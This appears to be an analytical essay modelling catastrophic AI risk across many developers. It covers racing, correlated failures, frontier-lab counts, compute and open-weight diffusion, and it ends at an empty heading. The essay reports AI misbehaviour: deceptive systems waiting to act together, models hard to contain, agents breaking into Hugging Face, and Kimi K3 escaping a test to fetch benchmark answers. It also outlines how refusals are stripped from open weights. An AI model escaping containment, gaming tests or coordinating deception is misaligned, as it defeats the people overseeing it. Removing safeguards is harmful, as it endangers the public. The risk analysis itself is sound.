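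| Soares | The time between the first dangerous AI and its deployment by anyone | A first team and others close behind | No, most actors respond badly | One team stops all dangerous AI |
| Barrett and Baum | One self-improving AI | One | Does not arise | Safe goals, confinement or deterrence |
| MTAIR | A network of linked questions | One or many | No, they share causes | Society changes course in time |
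| Froolow | Carlsmith's premises, with ranges | Same as Carlsmith | Draws premises separately, does not model developers | Same as Carlsmith |
| *Dimensional Characterization* | One AI agent | One | Does not arise | Developers halt before the dangerous level |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Paths from a first failure to permanent harm | Many | Not necessarily, institutions may share models | Intervention, or recovery afterwards |

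None of these models includes a separate estimate of the chance that one developer's failure would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Readers who disagree about that chance have to include their view of it in their estimate for another premise, where it gets mixed up with their views on alignment, warnings and the competence of governments.

### Estimates with no premises at all

Surveys often avoid the multi-stage problem by asking people for the total risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some of that spread may come from different assumptions about how many developers there will be and whether one failure is enough, but the totals alone cannot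 show how much.

The AI models also had to pick a primary cause. They chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time and competitive pressure 10% of the time. These categories overlap, because competition can cause a developer to lose control of its system. A forecaster might choose loss of control and still think that the best remedy is to slow the race between developers.

One expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel explained how the number of systems affected their answer. Over the next five years, this expert expected a growing collection of narrow AI agents, each pursuing its own limited goal, rather than a single superintelligence. A single superintelligence might lead to either a safe or a catastrophic outcome, depending on whether it was aligned, but the expert thought many weaker agents left more room for outcomes in between and spread the probabilities accordingly.

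## Calculating the chance that one uncorrected developer is enough

A small model with made-up numbers can show how much depends on whether one developer's failure is enough.

### Five leaders and twenty laggards

Suppose each of $n$ developers has a probability $p$ of a dangerous failure, such as losing control of a system that seeks power. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

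$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Five leaders with a 2% chance each give 9.6%. This formula counts every dangerous failure as a catastrophe. To allow for containment, let $s$ be the probability that a dangerous failure at one developer leads to global catastrophe, given everyone else's defences. Each developer then contributes $ps$ instead of $p$:

$$\text{risk} = 1-(1-ps)^n$$

For the leaders, let $s$ be 1, so each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Now add twenty laggards, each with a 10% chance of failure because they take less care. With $s$ standing for the laggards' value only, the total risk is

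$$1-(1-0.02)^5\,(1-0.1s)^{20}$$

The table shows this total, and what remains after correcting everyone in one group, so that nobody in it can fail.

| Laggards' $s$ | No correction | Correct all leaders | Correct all laggards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 88% | 9.6% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 18% | 9.6% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.01 | 11.4% | 2.0% | 9.6% |

The combined risk is close to the sum of the individual risks when those are small, so the leaders contribute about $5 \times 0.02 = 0.1$ and the laggards about $20 \times 0.1 \times s = 2s$. The two groups are equally dangerous at about $s = 0.05$. Correcting the leaders removes most of the risk if $s$ is 0.01, but almost none of it if $s$ is 1.

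Two people could therefore agree on the number of developers and how careless each one is, and still want opposite policies. Disagreement about $p$ matters less here, because a 10% chance of failure can't rise more than tenfold, while estimates of $s$ could plausibly differ by a factor of a hundred. The nearest published figures to $s$ are the superforecasters' 5% and Carlsmith's 40% for his fifth premise, which would give totals of 18% and 60%. The 5% and 40% figures are only rough substitutes for $s$, since they cover all power-seeking systems together.

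In this model, if a treaty corrects 24 of the 25 developers and misses one laggard, the remaining risk is $0.1s$, which is 10% if $s$ is 1 and 0.1% if $s$ is 0.01. MIRI's position is, in effect, that $s$ is close to 1 for anyone able to build a superintelligence.

The model leaves out how $s$ depends on who else has been careful. Leaders with safe systems can help contain a laggard's system. If correcting the leaders also cut the laggards' $s$ from 0.1 to 0.05, the total would fall from 26% to 9.5%, rather than to 18%. The model also leaves out harms that build up across many systems.

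### When developers fail together

Developers may not fail independently. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of failure and one failure is enough. If the failures are independent, the risk is about 65%. But if all ten use the same alignment method, and there is a 10% chance that it doesn't work, they either all fail or all succeed, and the risk is 10%.

The middle column below combines a 5% chance of a flaw that affects every developer with a further 5.3% chance, for each developer, of failing through its own mistakes. Each developer's overall chance of failing is therefore 10%.

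| Developers | Independent failures | Partly shared cause | Entirely shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | 10% |

If the risk comes entirely from a flaw that all developers share, cutting their number from twenty to one doesn't reduce it. Research that halves the chance of the flaw halves the risk, however many developers there are.

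That calculation kept $s$ at 1, which leaves out the main danger of shared failure, that no safe AI would remain to contain the unsafe ones. If $s$ is only 0.01 for a lone failure but 1 for a joint one, ten independent developers produce a total risk of 1%, while ten that fail together produce 10%. Correlation therefore lowers the total risk if one failure is enough anyway, but can raise it if rival AI systems could otherwise contain a lone failure.

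In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave several reasons to expect advanced AI systems to be similar. Running a trained system is relatively cheap, so its developer will probably deploy many copies, with small adjustments for different jobs. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to buy or license the system than to train their own. Those that do compete, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI, will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced systems to help build later ones, which may inherit their alignment, good or bad.

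Hubinger expected more reckless developers to appear once the cost had fallen. But he thought the best systems would by then be so far ahead that the newcomers' systems probably wouldn't threaten humanity's survival, so he expected $s$ to be low for laggards. He concluded that aligned and misaligned advanced systems were unlikely to exist at the same time, which made it critical to align the first one. He also feared that there would be no warning, because similar deceptive systems could all wait until they could succeed together.

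These reasons make a better case for similar algorithms than for similar goals. Companies adapt their models to different tasks with different data, which might change what the models try to do. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, this further training only points it at a task and doesn't change whether it is aligned. Even if he is right, similar AIs might not cooperate. Humans are built very similarly and often fight over resources. Developers could also catch a misaligned system early because it deceived them clumsily, and then build the next one differently.

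Today's models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect match. It suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and a common basic design may be responsible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. It warns against assuming that two models are independent just because different organizations made them.

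However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that such findings can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. In forecasting, for example, when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they share no flaw. Similar errors about the news are also only weak evidence that models would share a hidden desire for power.

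Correlation has the opposite effect inside a single company, because safeguards protect people as long as one of them works. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven real alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail under the same conditions, although they found notable differences. A company's $p$ may be much higher than its long list of safeguards suggests.

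### How the risk changes over time

A laggard's $s$ will not stay the same. Suppose twenty laggards each have a 2% chance of failure every year, and $s$ starts at 0.01. If growing capability multiplies $s$ by $a$ each year and better defences divide it by $b$, then after $t$ years

$$s_t = 0.01 \times (a/b)^t$$

as long as the result is below 1. The risk in the first year is 0.4%. If capability triples $s$ each year and defences only halve it, $s$ reaches 0.38 in the tenth year, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the decade is about 37%. If defences divide $s$ by four each year instead, the ten-year risk is 1.5%. So a low $s$ today is not enough to justify leaving laggards alone. It has to stay low.

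Real defences won't improve this smoothly, and both rates are guesses. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a similar race between capability and safety more formally. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, representing alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while the better firm's AI is below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and usually more likely the further the AI rises above it.

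For example, suppose the leader is one year of full-speed progress above the safety threshold and two years ahead of the follower. Safety research raises the threshold at half the firms' top speed. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower and the threshold both reach the leader's level after two years. Until then, the leader's existing system remains dangerous, though less so as safety improves. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research after that, the danger ends, but if the follower keeps racing, its system immediately exceeds the threshold.

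In this model, the follower may choose to slow down at that point, because a disaster would ruin it too. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race only if the risk is low enough, and that very high risk rules out permanent racing. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while. The model assumes that the follower adds no danger until it catches up, so it excludes the possibility that a less capable system causes a disaster through carelessness. It also has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research by spending more on it.

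### Honest mistakes and the unilateralist's curse

Even developers who care only about the common good can endanger everyone. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one had to decide it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to show that when any member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member makes the decision.

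In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If releasing an AI system has a true value of −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one developer would wrongly see a benefit about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of $N$ developers does so is $1-(1-0.16)^N$, the same formula as for independent failures. That chance is about 50% for four developers, 58% for five and 97% for twenty.

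Developers who know about the curse can allow for it by requiring a larger expected benefit before they act. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four an estimate of at least 1. In the AI example, this would cut the risk of a harmful release by four developers from 50% to 9%. If one of the four ignored the higher threshold, the risk would rise to 21%. Voting works better, since a majority of five developers would wrongly favour the release only about 3% of the time, but it protects people only if the outvoted developers accept the result.

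*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw in any group of independent agents, although rational agents would adjust for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could do so without talking to each other, but doubt that humans can manage the calculation in practice.

The calculation is also based on independent errors. AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. But the model leaves out profit and rivalry, which give developers reasons to overrate the benefits of a release. It also treats any single release as affecting everyone and impossible to contain.

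The curse applies in reverse to agreements that need everybody's consent. If twenty governments each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. A plan that needs every signature would therefore be very fragile. MIRI's draft avoids some of this difficulty by starting with two governments.

### How competition changes the odds

So far, each developer's $p$ has not depended on how many rivals it has. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which it does. Several teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the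 AI doesn't, there is a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", $e$, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the best safety level for each of $n$ teams is

$$\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or 1 if that is smaller. With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

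Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With enmity at 0.5, they produce these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | $\mu=1$, two teams | $\mu=1$, five teams | $\mu=6$, two teams | $\mu=6$, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

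When $\mu$ is 1, abandoning all precautions gains a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When $\mu$ is 6, it gains only a sixth of that, so capability matters much more than recklessness. More teams usually mean more risk, except when capability matters a lot and teams know only their own. In that case only the weakest teams take big risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win.

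In the model, the race ends when one team wins, so a reckless team that would have finished a year later can do no harm. In effect, $s$ is 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else. The model is therefore a poor test of whether laggards matter, because it assumes they don't. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, with no chance to notice a problem and fix it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and point out that it assumes a disaster would hurt all the firms equally. A more recent model of two rival countries, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), also makes the danger depend only on the winner's precautions.

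*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, so $s$ is 1 for everyone. In the model, labs decide how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research before AI reaches dangerous levels. The modeled chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

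Gan set the three-lab figure of 75% to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model doesn't provide independent evidence for it. The change in risk as labs are added is more informative. Gan divides the danger among the labs so that adding one doesn't increase the risk unless labs also change their behaviour. The whole increase from 53% to 81% therefore comes from labs speeding up. They speed up because, with more rivals, each lab has more prize money to win from the others and takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates.

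Correcting only one of the leading labs works badly in this model. If one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three labs to the same low level would cut the risk to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of that reduction. If Gan instead sets the risk with three racing labs at 25%, a common rule chosen to suit the labs' joint interests still cuts it to about 4%.

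*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry among more firms makes it faster and more dangerous. In its model, the industry's total resources stay fixed, but more of them go to speed and fewer to safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. A rival's catastrophe would hit them even if they dropped out, so they might as well try to win.

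It is less clear whether one careful developer can slow the others down. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to doing so. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the ratio of the prize's value to the value of each lab's business without it. When $N$ labs are level, rivals slow down if this ratio is greater than $N(N-2)$ and speed up if it is smaller. The threshold is 3 for three labs and 15 for five, so leading by example gets harder as more labs reach the front.

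In Gan's model, all labs have the same computing power and fixed spending on safety, and those that fall behind never catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has only two players and acknowledges that a real race may also involve private companies and smaller states. Because these models largely fix $s$ in advance, they are more useful for showing how competition between leaders could raise $p$ than for estimating $s$.

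## How many organizations are at the frontier

In Gan's model, catastrophe becomes more likely as more labs compete at the frontier. In late 2026, there could be anywhere from two to twenty frontier labs, depending on how "frontier" is defined.

### Months behind the best public model

A developer counts as within six months of the frontier if its best public model scores at least as high as the best public model from any developer six months earlier. Windows of three and twelve months work the same way.

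Only three developers are clearly within three months of the frontier, and all of them are American. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into a single score. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest among public models in November with 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60.

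The next two developers are close to the cutoffs. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Moonshot therefore misses the three-month group by two days, and Amazon falls within the six-month group by less than a week.

Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) are probably within six months of the frontier, but the evidence is thin. In September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was about as good at coding as the three-month-old Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But Meta's later Muse Wonder scored only 44 on Artificial Analysis' general index, 21 points below Fable 5.2. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 did slightly better than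 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, although none of the three passed more than 6% of attempts.

Including organizations up to twelve months behind the frontier adds another Chinese company, Z.ai, and probably Alibaba and DeepSeek. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier at hacking in October.

These counts depend heavily on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. If that difference applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, neither Moonshot nor Amazon belongs in the six-month group.

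### Legal thresholds and voluntary promises

Lawmakers need a definition that a company can check before it finishes training a model, so they mostly count the computing operations used in training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ operations. The research institute Epoch AI identified 33 models above that threshold by mid-2025. Twelve organizations in four countries trained them, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and the American start-up Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

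Counting developers by training compute can also leave out strong ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which is below the EU's threshold. xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 86 times as much, but Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later, scored slightly higher.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses almost the same thresholds. Few companies have publicly disclosed crossing the $10^{26}$ threshold, according to JD Supra. The first model above it in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

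The five American developers with the most computing power have almost certainly all crossed the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. SpaceXAI, which has the least computing power of the five, had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. Those chips would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about two days, using MIRI's figure of $10^{15}$ useful operations per second for each chip.

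The longest list comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Four more joined later. The signatories include Samsung and IBM, which are not close to building the best general-purpose models. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed.

| Way of counting | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Within three months, December 2026 | 3 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
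| Within six months | 5 to 7 | Also Amazon and Moonshot, probably Meta and SpaceXAI |
| Within twelve months | 8 to 10 | Also Z.ai, probably Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| California and New York thresholds | Probably at least 5 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI |
| EU threshold, mid-2025 | At least 12 | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
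| Seoul commitments | 20 | Companies from the US, China, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates |

The six-month count is probably the most useful for judging whether correcting the leaders is enough. Six months is roughly how long MIRI's treaty drafters thought the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone. A shorter list would leave out Moonshot, which could overtake a paused American leader within a few months.

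### Computing power, money and chips

Computing power is less evenly spread than the number of capable models suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
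| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

None of the five dominates. OpenAI has about 28% of their combined total and SpaceXAI 10%. The table leaves out Chinese developers, which Epoch AI had not yet covered, but they appear to have much less. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the largest American one. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China together account for nearly all the computing known to have been used to train frontier models.

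The companies that use this computing power often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI lab.

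Chip supply is even more concentrated. AI developers depend on TSMC for most of their logic chips, on ASML for the machines that make those chips, and on three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) for almost all their fast memory. Chip design is slightly less concentrated, because although Nvidia leads, Google designs the chips that provide around three quarters of its own computing power.

A single training run costs less than readers might expect from these numbers. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at MIRI's optimistic rate, Grok 4's training run would have cost about $280 million and Kimi K2.5's about $3 million. Real runs are less efficient, and a developer also has to pay for research, failed experiments and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about 35 runs the size of Grok 4's. It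 spent $433 million in all of 2023.

A newcomer can afford to copy a good model much more easily than to build a leading one. The companies that have recently come close to the frontier either already had huge resources, like Amazon and Meta, or got good results from relatively little computing, like Moonshot.

### Whether the group is growing

The number of organizations at the frontier seemed to grow very quickly in the summer of 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring above 50 in early June. By mid-July, Z.ai, SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot had joined them, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only three points behind the leader.

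Over a longer period, the number of developers near the frontier grew more slowly. In Epoch AI's scores from 19 May 2026, OpenAI and Google were within three months of the frontier, and Anthropic missed that cutoff by half a point, well inside the margin of error. Meta was the only other developer within six months. By December, the number within six months had risen from four to between five and seven, including a Chinese company, but the group at the very top had hardly changed. The two counts use different tests, so the increase is only approximate.

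Falling prices help the companies just behind the frontier. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of its September model, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the four best models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models and describes the open field as much more crowded.

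The leading developers' computing budgets are growing faster than the supply of AI chips. Anthropic's budget is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If this continues, the leaders will take a rising share of the supply, but it can't continue for very long unless chip production speeds up too. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

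The leaders might also pull away by using their own AI to do research. Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader doubles its pace. A year later, the leader has made two years of ordinary progress and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from three months of ordinary progress to 15. But the leader passed the follower's new level only seven and a half months earlier. Measuring the lag in calendar time can therefore make a widening gap look smaller than it is.

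The best evidence that this has started comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic report on automated research for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic then gave METR access to internal data. In its November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports that conclusion.

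Google's experience seems different. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing and organizational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

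Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, Google may need AI help just to stay on its old trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing changes since October, or speaking loosely. He gave no measurement, so the October figures deserve more weight.

METR's finding concerns only Anthropic, and a faster leader does not necessarily gain a bigger lead, because followers can use public AI models for their own research. If the follower in the example sped up by half, it would be only four and a half months behind after a year. So far there is little sign of the gap widening among public models. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 93 days, less than the four-month average for the best open-weight models earlier in 2026. AI-assisted research may well be extending the leaders' advantage, but if so, it is mostly in models the public can't use.

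### Unreleased models

Rankings are uncertain even for public models. In early September, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's index had Astra two points ahead. A day after publishing its ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index, dropping a test that had become too easy and giving more weight to private tests to keep developers from gaming the results. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks and that open-weight developers may do this more aggressively.

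A bigger problem is that the rankings omit the leaders' best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about these models and said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Sources like these may exaggerate, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

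Anthropic itself had described one such system in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), its staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company called it one of many exploratory versions it trains but does not intend to release.

If the best internal models are four months ahead of the best public ones, Moonshot is about seven months behind the true frontier instead of three, unless it also has a better unreleased model. The group within six months of the frontier might then shrink to Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google, which also has unreleased systems. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the gap is four months.

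Keeping a model private may reduce misuse by customers, but it doesn't prevent loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

### Overseeing a short list

Some forms of oversight are much easier when there are few frontier developers. Evaluators could work full time inside three to seven companies, which would be hard to arrange at twenty. The three leading companies are all American, so Congress could cover them with one law. Covering every developer within a year of the frontier would require both the American and Chinese governments, but possibly no others. Classified projects could be an exception, since no public count includes them.

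Each developer matters more when there are fewer of them. If inspectors miss one of ten developers that pose equal risks, a tenth of the risk remains, compared with a third if they miss one of three. With three developers, only two others have AI systems that might help contain the one that fails. A company in such a small group also has more bargaining power, because a government that wants it to slow down may depend on its models.

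The list would need frequent updates. California's technology department must review the state's definitions once a year, but in 2026 four developers passed the same capability mark within six weeks. Regulators would also need to monitor the models companies train and use internally, since a rule that took effect only at release would miss the strongest models.

Data-centre owners could help identify the organizations at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from a few large owners, who could hardly fail to notice the amount needed to train a frontier model. Requiring those owners to report very large customers would probably reveal a new American contender before its first model appeared in any ranking. This would work less well for Google, which owns its data centres and designs most of its own chips, or for a developer like Moonshot, which needs far less computing to stay close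 behind the frontier.

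## How quickly open-weight models spread frontier capabilities

Data-centre owners can notice who trains a frontier model, but a person who downloads a finished one may never need a large data centre. Training is the most expensive step, and users of an open-weight model don't have to pay for it because the developer already has. The number of organizations able to use such models can therefore grow very large even if few can train them.

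### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for attacks, block dangerous requests, ban customers, fix a broken safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. Anyone can then copy the files, share them and run them unmonitored. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers have little means of enforcing one. Meta's open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's terms prohibited it.

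The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a better version after release. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) recalled in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot has since released a successor, but that doesn't change the copies of K3 people already have.

Refusals are also easy to remove. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, which changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on examples of compliance. In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single GPU. The same year, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in 13 open chat models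 depended on a single direction in their internal activity. Erasing that direction disabled refusal without further training. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Only one person needs to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, because that person can publish the altered model for others to use. For people who want the safeguards gone, removal is therefore a best-shot good, meaning that the most successful single effort determines what everyone gets. AISI's testers hardly needed to remove safeguards from DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and they asked again when it did.

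Running the largest models still takes many high-end chips. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold the model, four more than MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Buying them would cost roughly $600,000 at MIRI's 2025 prices, but renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40 an hour. Most users would pay a hosting company instead. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack, at the developers' list prices, at about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, versus $85 with the older Claude models it used for comparison.

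People can also use a smaller model and accept a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. According to Mozilla, the best open model that could run on one server in September 2026 scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that could run on one GPU scored 23 points below.

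### Publication, distillation and theft

Publishing a model gives it to everyone at once, but a rival can also acquire a model's capabilities without the owner's consent. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't obtain the stronger model's weights and learns only from answers that the other company's safeguards let through.

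The Decoder reported that in the summer of 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days in total before K3 launched, so any copying from that model must have been quick. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking. If that is right, safeguards on a closed model also limit what other developers can copy from it. However, Moonshot's next model was far better at hacking three months later, after much more training by Moonshot itself.

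Theft is the only one of these routes that could directly spread a model nobody outside its developer can use. If such a model is about the size of Kimi K3, copying it over a one-gigabit connection would take about three and a half hours. Limiting outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed would extend this to about two weeks and give security staff more time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025.

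A thief may also publish stolen weights. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. A spy agency would more likely keep its copy secret. The lag could then fall almost to zero without changing any published estimate.

### Measuring the lag

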